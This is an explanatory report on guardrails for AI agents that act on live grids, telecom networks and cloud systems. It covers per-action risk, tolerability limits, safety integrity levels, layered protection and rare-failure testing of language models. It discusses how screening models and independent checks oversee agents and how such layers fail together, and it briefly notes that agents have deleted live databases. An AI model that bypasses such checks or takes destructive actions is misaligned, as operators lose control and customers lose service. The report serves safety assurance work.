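# Guardrails for AI systems that act on live infrastructure: judging the risk of each automated action

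## What changes when an AI system can act on live infrastructure

Live infrastructure is equipment and software that is currently delivering a service, such as the substations that feed a city, the pumps that hold pressure in a water main, the routers that carry phone calls, or the servers behind a cloud platform. A wrong change to any of it affects users or physical equipment immediately. Operators have long used software to monitor these systems and, in narrow cases, to adjust them. Some now let AI systems choose and issue the commands. *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), contrasts a failing AI model at a bank, which may send someone a needless fraud alert, with a failing AI-enabled control system at an electricity or water company, which may cut off power or water.

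Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as breakers, valves and pumps. Engineers often divide it into levels using the Purdue model, which puts sensors and actuators at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, wrote guidance on AI in OT with seven partner agencies. They say predictive machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3, while language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, well away from the machinery. An agent (software that plans its own steps and operates tools, here with a language model at its core) that could open a breaker would remove that separation. Telecom networks and cloud platforms have less physical machinery,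 but a bad command there affects customers just as directly.

### From advice to closed-loop control

An action here is one command that would change the state of live infrastructure. Reading data and giving advice are not actions. When an AI system only advises, a person reads the recommendation and enters the command. When it acts with approval, the system writes the command and a person approves it before it runs. In closed-loop control, the system measures, acts and measures again, and people see the result afterwards. Thermostats have long used closed-loop control, but an AI system, unlike a thermostat, can write its own plans.

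*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in network and cloud operations, divides the same range into four levels: a copilot that reads and summarises, an analyst that runs queries and names a probable cause, a planner that drafts changes and may carry out a limited set of them, and a closed-loop controller. Telecom companies have their own scale of autonomy levels for whole networks. Bilal and colleagues argue that mistakes at the lower levels mostly waste time and mislead people, while mistakes at the upper levels lead to unsafe changes and late rollbacks. They acknowledge that they inferred this from what each level permits and did not measure it, but it is hard to dispute. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

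### Why operators want automated action

Some faults develop faster than people can respond. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the last customers waited about 17 hours for power. Heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, which covers the final investigation report, says staff had to switch shunt reactors (devices that lower excess voltage) by hand, which was far too late. This is a good argument for automation but a weaker one for AI, because a simple rule triggered by voltage could switch a reactor.

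The case for AI rests more on volume and variety. Bilal and colleagues describe tools, changes and alerts that have multiplied faster than the teams handling them. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, an agent that watches the radio part of its German mobile network, had identified 237,000 events in 2026 when TelecomTV published *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026). The company credits the agent with cutting the handling of major events from hours to around a minute. Both figures are the operator's own, and the first counts events the agent identified, not changes it made. Deutsche Telekom argued in its factsheet *RAN Guardian Agent* (2025) that rules-based automation falls short as networks grow more complex. Staffing is another motive. Hirniak (2026) warns in *People are critical infrastructure, too* that utilities may lose skilled people to technology firms,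 though as president of a staffing company Hirniak has an interest in the point. Deutsche Telekom is still keeping human approval for critical changes, as Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*.

### How different kinds of automation go wrong

Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote and can read. It goes wrong when something happens that they didn't anticipate. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives an example from October 2025. DynamoDB is a database service that many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on, and customers' software finds it through DNS, the internet's address book. One program wrote plans for which addresses to list. Three independent copies of a second program applied the plans. Before applying a plan, each copy checked once that it was newer than the one in force.

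On the night of 19 October one copy ran unusually slowly. While it worked down its list, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then wrote its old plan over the new one, because it relied on a check that had been correct when it ran but was now long out of date. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which left the address record for the whole region empty. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to. AWS describes no machine learning in this chain of events.

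A learned controller learns its behaviour from data instead of following written rules. A pump controller might learn a town's daily demand and set pressures better than any rule would, until a large factory opens and demand no longer resembles the training data. When such a mismatch develops gradually, CISA and ASD's ACSC call it "model drift", and they note that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. The controller may keep issuing commands with no outward sign that conditions no longer match its training data.

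Language-model agents can fail on unfamiliar input as well, and they bring two further problems. One is that they may act on false information about the system. The model may hallucinate, producing a plausible but untrue reading or explanation, or it may rely on an outdated manual. Bilal and colleagues call a coherent diagnosis with little connection to the system under investigation "narrative drift". A command based on such a diagnosis can be correct for the network it describes but wrong for the real one.

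The other problem is sampling variation. Engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's choice of words, so the same alarm can lead to different commands on different days. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. They tried to remove the randomness by setting the "temperature", which controls it, to zero where the model allowed. Results still varied from run to run, for reasons such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on shared servers. They score consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Outcome consistency was low for every model. An agent's correct response to an alarm yesterday is therefore weak evidence that it will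 respond correctly today, so a guardrail has to examine the command itself and not the agent's record.

Learned controllers and language-model agents are both probabilistic AI systems, meaning that no readable set of rules determines their output in advance and they make errors on some fraction of inputs. The error rate alone is not enough to judge the risk of letting them act on live infrastructure.

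### Why 99.9% says little

A fictional regional telecom operator with a million customers has an AI agent that proposes 500 changes a day. Of these, 99.9% are correct, which still leaves one wrong change every two days, or about 180 a year. Whether this is tolerable depends almost entirely on which changes are wrong.

Suppose 490 of the daily changes each adjust a single cell, the area that one antenna serves, and ten alter the core, the equipment that all the cells share. A wrong cell change gives 300 customers bad service for 20 minutes, which is 6,000 customer-minutes. A wrong core change cuts off 400,000 customers for two hours, which is 48 million. The agent's errors might be spread evenly across all changes, or half of them might be in core changes. Some concentration in the core seems likely, because core changes are rarer and more varied, so the agent has fewer examples to draw on.

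| | Errors spread evenly | Half of errors on the core |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on core changes | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Wrong cell changes per year | about 179 | about 91 |
| Wrong core changes per year | about 4 | about 91 |
| Customer-minutes lost per year | about 176 million | about 4.4 billion |

The two agents are equally accurate, but one does 25 times as much harm as the other. Even when the errors are spread evenly, the four core errors cause more than 99% of the damage.

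A better measure multiplies the chance that an action breaks a limit by the average harm when it does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) writes this as

*R* ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

with the warning that severity is often heavy-tailed in AI agents: most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. The product is still an average, though. Eight thousand wrong cell changes and one wrong core change come to the same 48 million customer-minutes, and no operator would regard them as the same event. It therefore makes sense to fix a limit on the harm from any single event and to call an action that exceeds it a severe error. If the telecom operator sets its limit at one million customer-minutes, every core error in the example is severe and no cell error is. The number to watch is then the frequency of severe errors, about which the 99.9% is silent.

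Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for much the same reason, since averaging can hide a rare catastrophe. Their own severity scale is still rather flat. It weights a high-severity violation at 1 and a low-severity one at 0.25, a ratio of four, compared with 8,000 in the telecom example. They also tested agents on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service, so their error rates do not carry over to networks, and stronger models have come out since. Their distinction between assistance and automation does carry over. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works alone.

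### The path of one change

One afternoon, phones in a small town served by the fictional operator start dropping calls. The agent responds in six steps, and a guardrail can apply at each one. A guardrail here means any check or limit outside the agent that can stop, shrink, delay or reverse its action.

An automated action begins with telemetry, the stream of counters, alarms and logs from the equipment. A guardrail can reject readings that are too old or that disagree with a second source. Bilal and colleagues would also grade the evidence by trust. Under their scheme, free text in a chat log may suggest an idea, but the system should not make a change based on it without an independent check.

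The agent next concludes that a neighbouring antenna points too high and is interfering. At this stage, a guardrail can require a test that might prove the diagnosis wrong. Bilal and colleagues recommend at least one such test before any change with a broad blast radius. An action's blast radius is the largest set of equipment, data or customers it could affect if it went wrong.

The agent then writes a command to increase the antenna's downward tilt from four degrees to six. If it can write only structured commands like this, and its credentials let it change only a few settings within fixed ranges, many bad commands become impossible to send. A Samsung engineer quoted in Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks* gives similar examples, such as an agent that may only modify one slice of the network or restart one function.

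Before the command runs, an independent check compares it with the operator's policy and with conditions that must always hold, such as emergency calls still connecting. Bilal and colleagues insist that the agent must not be able to bypass this check. They add that even a sound check covers only the properties in its model, and that stale evidence, a bug in the checker or a faulty motor on the antenna can defeat it. The DynamoDB failure suggests repeating time-sensitive checks when the command executes.

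Execution can happen in stages. If the same correction applies to 40 antennas, the operator can change one, watch the dropped calls for ten minutes and then continue. The order of changes also matters, because a network can pass through unsafe states on its way to a correct one. A guardrail at this step limits the pace of the rollout and halts it when metrics such as dropped calls worsen.

The last step is rollback, which returns the antenna to a four-degree tilt if calls keep dropping. Reversibility means whether, how completely and how fast the earlier state can be restored, and it varies widely between actions. A tilt change can be reversed quickly, although this doesn't recover the calls already dropped. A deleted customer database may be impossible to recover, and agents have deleted live databases. The check that a backup exists should therefore come before execution.

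Engineers have tested many parts of the sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback, but not the full sequence with a language model controlling it. Bilal and colleagues found 13 language-model systems that researchers or companies had tried in network or cloud operations. Eight only read data and diagnose problems, while the other five propose changes or make limited ones. No study took any of those five through the full sequence.

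### What a check can decide

Bilal and colleagues define their check formally as a choice between allow and deny, and then surround a denial with safer alternatives and a handover to people. In practice an operator has five verdicts to choose from:

- Execute the command as proposed. This suits the single antenna, where the harm is small and the way back is short.
- Execute it in part. The agent asked for 40 antennas and gets one, or asked for a large adjustment and gets a small one.
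- Simulate it first, in a digital twin: a simulation kept in step with the real network. This costs time, and the answer is only as good as the twin.
- Ask a person, who should see the command, the evidence and the rollback plan together. At one minute each, 500 requests a day would take more than eight hours, so an operator cannot send everything this way and expect real scrutiny.
- Refuse. The command does not run, and the agent may propose a safer one. Refusal has a price too, because the calls in the town are still dropping.

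Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung all told Fierce Network that the operator, not the vendor, must set the conditions behind these verdicts. This includes choosing a default for when the check crashes or nobody answers the request for approval. Refusing the action, which leaves things as they are, is the sensible default for an antenna tilt but may be the most dangerous choice on a grid that is 90 seconds from collapse.

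## How much risk to accept: tolerability limits and safety integrity levels

The fictional telecom operator has set its limit for a single event at one million customer-minutes, but it still has to decide how often it will accept an error that exceeds that limit. That frequency is its risk ceiling. Engineers in hazardous industries set their risk ceilings before they choose any controls. An operator that buys its guardrails first may be tempted to declare the remaining risk acceptable, whatever it is.

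### Three regions of risk

The best-known method comes from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. HSE wrote the first version for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The method uses an upper and a lower limit to divide risks into three regions. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. A risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

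HSE sets the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, who usually has had no say in taking the risk. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both. Under a separate limit for disasters, an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years.

ALARP means that an organisation has to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for sites that handle dangerous substances, applies this test. Suppose a severe outage costs the telecom operator £5 million. A check that costs £200,000 a year and prevents one such outage every two years saves £2.5 million a year, so the operator should buy it. A further check that costs £2 million a year and prevents one outage in 1,000 years saves £5,000 a year, so the operator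 can reasonably decline it.

The limits are easy to misuse. HSE describes the document as an account of how its own inspectors evaluate risk and doesn't expect most businesses to read it. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry often gets the limits wrong. One mistake is to apply a whole limit to a single hazard, when it covers a person's risk from all hazards together. The same applies to outages. If the telecom operator can accept one severe outage in 20 years from all causes, floods, cut cables and human mistakes will account for most of that, which might leave one in 100 years for the AI agent. HSE's figures concern deaths, so the operator can use the method but has to choose its own numbers.

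### Why service targets are not enough

Grids and networks already have reliability targets, but the one electricity planners use is a poor guide to the risk of an automated command. Planners use loss-of-load expectation, the number of hours a year in which they expect demand to exceed supply, which they calculate by adding up the chance of a shortfall in each of the year's 8,760 hours. Great Britain has long planned for three hours a year, and many North American planners for one day in ten years. The target measures whether there is enough generating capacity, so it captures little of the risk from bad commands. The Iberian grid collapsed because of excess voltage, not a shortage of power stations. The measure also counts an hour without power in one village the same as an hour without power across the country.

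Telecom and cloud companies set targets for availability, the share of time that a service works. A target of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, which cloud engineers call an error budget. Teams can keep making changes until the budget runs out, then they pause risky changes until the service recovers. An error budget suits an AI agent's small errors well, because a run of them slows the agent down even before anyone has found the cause.

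An error budget doesn't suit severe errors. A million customers have about 526 billion customer-minutes in a year, so a 99.99% target allows the telecom operator to lose about 53 million of them. One wrong core change loses 48 million, so the operator could have a severe outage every year and still meet its target. A 99.9% target allows 526 million, and even the earlier agent with evenly spread errors would meet it while causing about four severe outages a year. An operator therefore needs an error budget for frequent small failures and a separate limit for rare large ones.

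### From a yearly ceiling to a limit per change

Suppose the telecom operator accepts one severe outage in 100 years from its agent, which makes 500 changes a day, or 182,500 a year. The average chance of a severe error per change can then be at most

0.01 ÷ 182,500 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 5.5 in 100 million. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year instead gives about 1.1 in a million per hour.

The yearly limit on outages should stay fixed. If the agent makes ten times as many changes, the limit on risk per change has to become ten times as strict, or the operator will have ten times as many outages without having decided to accept them.

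The limit per change is also an average over very different changes. In this example, only the ten daily core changes, or 3,650 a year, can cause a severe outage. If the operator gives them the whole allowance, each can have a 2.7 in a million chance of severe error, which is 50 times the average limit for the same number of severe outages. This works only if the effects of cell changes stay small. A bad cell change loses 6,000 customer-minutes of service, so an agent that repeats it across 167 cells also causes a severe outage.

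Suppose the agent makes a severe error once in 10,000 changes, a rate between those of the two agents in the earlier table. It would then issue about 18 severe commands a year, but the operator can accept at most 0.01 a year, so their frequency has to fall about 1,800-fold. Better training might provide part of that reduction, but proving it would take a very large amount of testing, so most of the reduction has to come from guardrails.

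### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, has a four-level scale for how reliable such a guardrail needs to be. The levels, called safety integrity levels (SILs), apply to safety functions, such as a switch that closes a valve when a tank is nearly full, not to the equipment those functions protect. Each time a safety function has to act is called a demand. In the telecom example, the guardrail would have the SIL, and the agent would be the source of the demands.

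| Level | Low demand: chance of failure per demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

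PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, gives these figures for the two modes. Pepperl+Fuchs, another manufacturer, puts the boundary between the modes at one demand a year.

Eighteen severe commands a year put the telecom guardrail in the high-demand column. Its limit of 1.1 in a million per hour falls in SIL 1, the least strict band, though close to the edge of SIL 2. The SIL 1 label is misleading because it makes the limit sound easy to meet. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the calculation for low demand, which divides the tolerable frequency of the hazard by the frequency of demands. For the telecom operator, that is 0.01 ÷ 18.25, or about one failure in 1,800 demands, which would be SIL 3 in the low-demand column.

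The two answers differ because the high-demand column assumes a device that works until it breaks. Suppose a relay stops every bad command but breaks about once in 100 years. Bad commands arrive about every 20 days, so one gets through soon after the relay breaks, causing the one outage in 100 years that the ceiling allows. A screening model, an AI model that reads each proposed action and allows, blocks or escalates it, misses a certain share of bad commands even when it is working normally. To meet the same ceiling, it can miss no more than one in about 1,800. An operator that saw "SIL 1" and bought a model that catches nine bad commands in ten would have nearly two severe outages a year.

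SIL calculations are also limited to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, as the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) makes clear. A design mistake, such as a wrong rule in a guardrail, is a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the same conditions do. IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures mainly by prescribing careful development methods, for which there is no failure rate to calculate.

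A SIL certificate is therefore evidence that a manufacturer followed agreed practice and that its hardware calculations fell within the required band. Ladkin (2008) reports that HSE uses the standard behind that practice to judge whether a system's risk is ALARP. But the certificate does not prove that the guardrail has the right rules for a particular network. The standard defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so a grid or water company can often apply it directly. Most telecom outages don't fit that definition, and for them a SIL can serve only as an analogy.

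Under IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, a company may not assume that its ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless it built the system to the safety standard. If the telecom operator followed this rule, it could not assume that its agent would make only one severe error in 100 years, however good the agent's record looked.

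### Sharing the reduction among several guardrails

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method for dividing the 1,800-fold reduction among several guardrails. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes the basic procedure. The analyst starts with an event that could lead to an accident, estimates how often it happens and compares this with a target frequency. The gap between the two is the reduction the safety system has to supply. If other layers of protection already exist, the analyst first multiplies the estimated frequency by each layer's chance of failure.

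For the telecom operator the calculation might look like this, with invented failure rates:

| Layer | Severe commands it lets through | Severe commands left per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 18.25 |
| Fixed limits on what the agent may change | 1 in 10 | 1.8 |
| Independent check against the operator's rules | 1 in 20 | 0.09 |
| Staged rollout with automatic rollback | 1 in 5 | 0.018 |
| Human approval | 1 in 2 | 0.009 |

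Four fairly ordinary guardrails just meet the ceiling of 0.01 severe outages a year, but multiplying their failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose the last three all rely on the same telemetry, and it is wrong in just 1% of the cases that reach them. In those cases, the independent check passes the command, the rollout looks healthy and the person sees nothing odd. These cases alone produce about 0.018 severe outages a year, nearly twice the ceiling. Stricter rules would not help because they would be applied to the same false readings.

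Layers do fail together in practice. On 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the tank had a gauge for staff to watch and an independent switch that should have stopped the flow automatically. These layers were separate on paper, but the gauge stuck, the switch did not work, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

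The method also depends heavily on the analyst's estimates. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill of fuel storage tanks*, which HSE commissioned after Buncefield, examined 15 studies of much the same hazard and found inconsistent results, partly because analysts used poor data and treated dependencies between layers in different ways. Estimates for AI agents will probably vary even more, because fuel tanks are older and better understood. The analysis is still worth doing, because the operator has to write down each assumption and others can then challenge it. Operators also have alternatives, since IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) offers several methods for choosing a SIL and lets the choice depend on the industry and the circumstances.

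### Where AI fits in the standards

Engineers wrote most of these standards for systems whose behaviour follows from a specification. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. The report notes that mature safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it. It offers guidance but sets no requirements.

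It classifies an AI system partly by the job it does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety function (A1 if it can make automated decisions, A2 if not) |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety function but does not run in it |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Sits outside and, because of separation and limits on its behaviour, cannot affect it |

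It also sorts AI technology by how well engineers can assure its safety. For Class I, existing safety standards are enough. Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, the committee knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough at levels A, B or C. Deep-learning models tend to fall in Class II or III, and a language-model agent is probably in Class III, so it is safest for an operator to keep such an agent at level D.

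The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The telecom agent does this by sending the guardrail 18 severe commands a year. To reach level D, the operator would need fixed limits that hold whatever the agent does. A screening model is at level A1 if the operator counts on it to meet the ceiling, because it then makes automated decisions inside the safety function. If the operator can meet the ceiling without it, the model is an extra precaution and level C fits better. In a layer of protection analysis, it would be prudent to give a screening model no credit at first.

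Ladkin (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, wrote that the draft report's authors "had got the wrong end of the stick". Ladkin cited work at Cambridge in which neural networks trained on the same data in a different order behaved differently. If this is right, evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next, even when the supplier has changed almost nothing.

ISO and IEC are now drafting requirements in a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the British standards body's notice of the proposal, explains that it is needed because existing standards do not deal comprehensively with AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI. The scope includes conventional safety functions that protect against an AI-controlled system, as in the telecom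 example. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project listing, adds that companies should use the specification together with existing safety standards.

All three parts became committee drafts in February 2026, according to ISO (2026). A committee draft is an early version for the committee's experts to study and comment on. Comments on the third part closed in April, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* records, and it was still a committee draft in June. Operators that gave AI agents control in the first half of 2026 therefore had guidance to consult but no finished AI safety specification to meet.

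### Whether matching people is good enough

TR 5469 holds that the level of safety a system needs does not depend on whether it uses AI. This rules out special leniency for AI but does not set the level. One candidate is the performance of the people the AI replaces. The report's examples of acceptance criteria include a similar, established principle called GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one.

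The best argument for the human benchmark is that waiting for an even safer agent means more outages in the meantime. Suppose the telecom operator's engineers cause a severe outage once in ten years on average, and the agent with its guardrails would cause one once in 20 years. If the operator waits six years for a version that would cause one once in 100 years, it should expect 0.6 severe outages in that time instead of 0.3. It gains nothing by waiting if it could have deployed the agent now and improved it later. People can also be too slow, as in the Iberian blackout, and keeping a person in charge can add risks. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know about black ice and takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too cautiously.

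The first argument for a stricter limit is that an agent can make many more changes than engineers do. "The human error rate" can mean errors per change or errors per year. If engineers make 20 changes a day and cause one severe outage in ten years, their rate is one outage per 73,000 changes. An agent with the same rate per change that makes 500 changes a day will cause a severe outage about every five months.

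The other argument is that an AI's errors are correlated. Engineers at ten telecom companies make different mistakes on different days, but if all ten companies use the same model, a faulty update or an unusual input could lead to the same mistake at all of them at once. Suppose each company has one severe outage in 100 years. With independent errors, the country has ten separate outages over the century, and people can usually borrow a phone on another network. With fully correlated errors, it has one outage in which all ten networks fail and nobody can call an ambulance. Each company's average is the same in both cases. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is a precedent for judging such events separately.

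The human benchmark is a convincing minimum if the operator counts errors per year and compares agents with people doing similar work. An agent that causes severe outages more often than the people it replaced is hard to defend, and refusing one that causes them less often also harms customers. The benchmark is too weak as a final standard, because ALARP would still require an inexpensive improvement to an agent that already outperforms people, and a comparison within one company cannot reveal a failure shared by ten companies. The strictest limits should therefore apply to commands that the same model could get wrong in many places at once, such as changes to core software. Matching a competent engineer is probably enough for adjusting the tilt of a single antenna.

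## How much testing it takes to show that an error is rare

An operator needs evidence that its AI agent's rate of severe errors stays below whatever ceiling it chooses. The obvious evidence is a long record without a severe error, and a short calculation gives the required length.

### The rule of three

Suppose every change has the same chance *p* of a severe error, and the outcome of one change has no effect on the next. The chance that *n* changes in a row all go well is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves

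(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is a useful check on reports of perfect behaviour. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a safety study that found no case of a particular fault in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only rates above about one in 930.

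The fictional telecom operator's ceiling of one severe outage in 100 years worked out at 5.5 per 100 million changes. To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this ceiling, the operator needs about 55 million changes without a severe error, which takes 300 years at 500 changes a day. Making more changes a day doesn't shorten this, because the limit per change falls in proportion. A first year without a severe error shows only that the agent causes fewer than three severe outages a year, which is 300 times the ceiling. If one severe error does occur, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the operator needs 470 years.

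### Why testing alone runs out

Two papers from 1993 used this kind of arithmetic to make a general argument. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

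Fixing bugs during testing doesn't save enough time, because the bugs that remain rarely cause failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the expected wait.

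The telecom ceiling is about 10,000 times looser than the requirement in Butler and Finelli's example, so the operator's position is less hopeless. Butler and Finelli also identify an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but that engineers can test quickly, which suits AI agents rather well. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from over a million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 16 days for one with a single input a month. They set this case aside because real-time systems seldom qualify, but an agent that makes 500 changes a day might. The limit for each of its core changes was 2.7 in a million, so about 1.1 million simulated core changes would be enough. At one minute each, 100 simulators would finish in about eight days.

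Those eight days of testing would prove that the error is rare only if the simulator reproduced every condition that makes the agent fail, including conditions that arise once in a million changes. A person or a program would also have to judge a million outcomes, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

### Starting from what engineers already believe

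The rule of three leaves out what the engineers knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. They find that, for an observer who starts with no knowledge, an agent that has run for a period *t*₀ without failure has a *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for a further period *t* without failure. After ten years without failure, the agent has an even chance of lasting ten more and a 9% chance of lasting another 100. To claim more than this, an observer needs a strong prior belief and a justification for it.

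Choosing that belief is risky because an optimistic choice leads to an optimistic result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced. The engineers state only the part of their belief they can defend, and the calculation fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible.

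Suppose the telecom engineers are 90% sure, from design reviews and offline tests, that the agent with its guardrails causes at most one severe outage in 1,000 years. They have no view on the other 10%. The worst case puts the 90% at exactly one in 1,000 years and the 10% just above the ceiling of one in 100, since a clean record does least to rule out an agent that only narrowly fails. After *t* clean years, their confidence that the agent meets the ceiling is

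0.9e^(−0.001t) ÷ [0.9e^(−0.001t) + 0.1e^(−0.01t)].

This method reaches 95% confidence after 83 years instead of 300 if the engineers begin 90% sure, and after 173 years if they begin 80% sure. In the first case, most of the final confidence comes from the engineers' initial judgement, because 83 years of perfect operation only raise it from 90% to 95%. The method is still worth using because it shows how much of a safety claim rests on judgement, which the operator can then ask the engineers to defend.

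Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that testing can be pointless when one test may resemble the next. They find that an assessor who starts without enough confidence will eventually become less confident even if the results are favourable, and that each failure greatly increases the testing required.

The quality of the records matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned move or intervenes. If the logs record that the monitor was wrong, but not whether it wrongly allowed a move or wrongly intervened, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious. An operator should therefore record whether each guardrail error was a needless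 refusal or a missed danger.

### Making rare failures common enough to measure

Direct testing is slow because almost every run ends well, and a few good runs can be misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 per request.

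Importance sampling needs fewer runs. The tester runs a copy of the model that has been altered to fail more often. To correct for the alteration, the tester weights each failure by the probability of that exact output from the real model divided by its probability from the copy. Suppose 1,000 runs of the copy produce ten failures, each 10,000 times less likely to come from the real model than from the copy. The real model's estimated failure rate is 10 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million.

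Angell and colleagues alter the copy by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They can estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and overall need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go much further by retraining the copy's weights. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, a very small language model, using events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. About 1,100 samples gave an estimate within a factor of ten at least 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Including the computation used for retraining, the saving in computation was still more than 800-fold. The telecom limit of 5.5 in 100 million lies within the tested range, but the events were far simpler than a bad command. In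 each, a chosen word or word fragment had to appear in a text of up to 50 such pieces.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimated how often a model still makes a mistake after being trained to avoid it, which is closer to an operator's problem. They trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to write secure code. They then reversed the effect of the training and continued past the starting point until insecure code became common. There they measured the failure rate and how fast it was changing, and extrapolated back to the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled runs per measurement, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

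Other methods leave the model unchanged. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling towards half-finished outputs that look likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into stages, much as a one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance.

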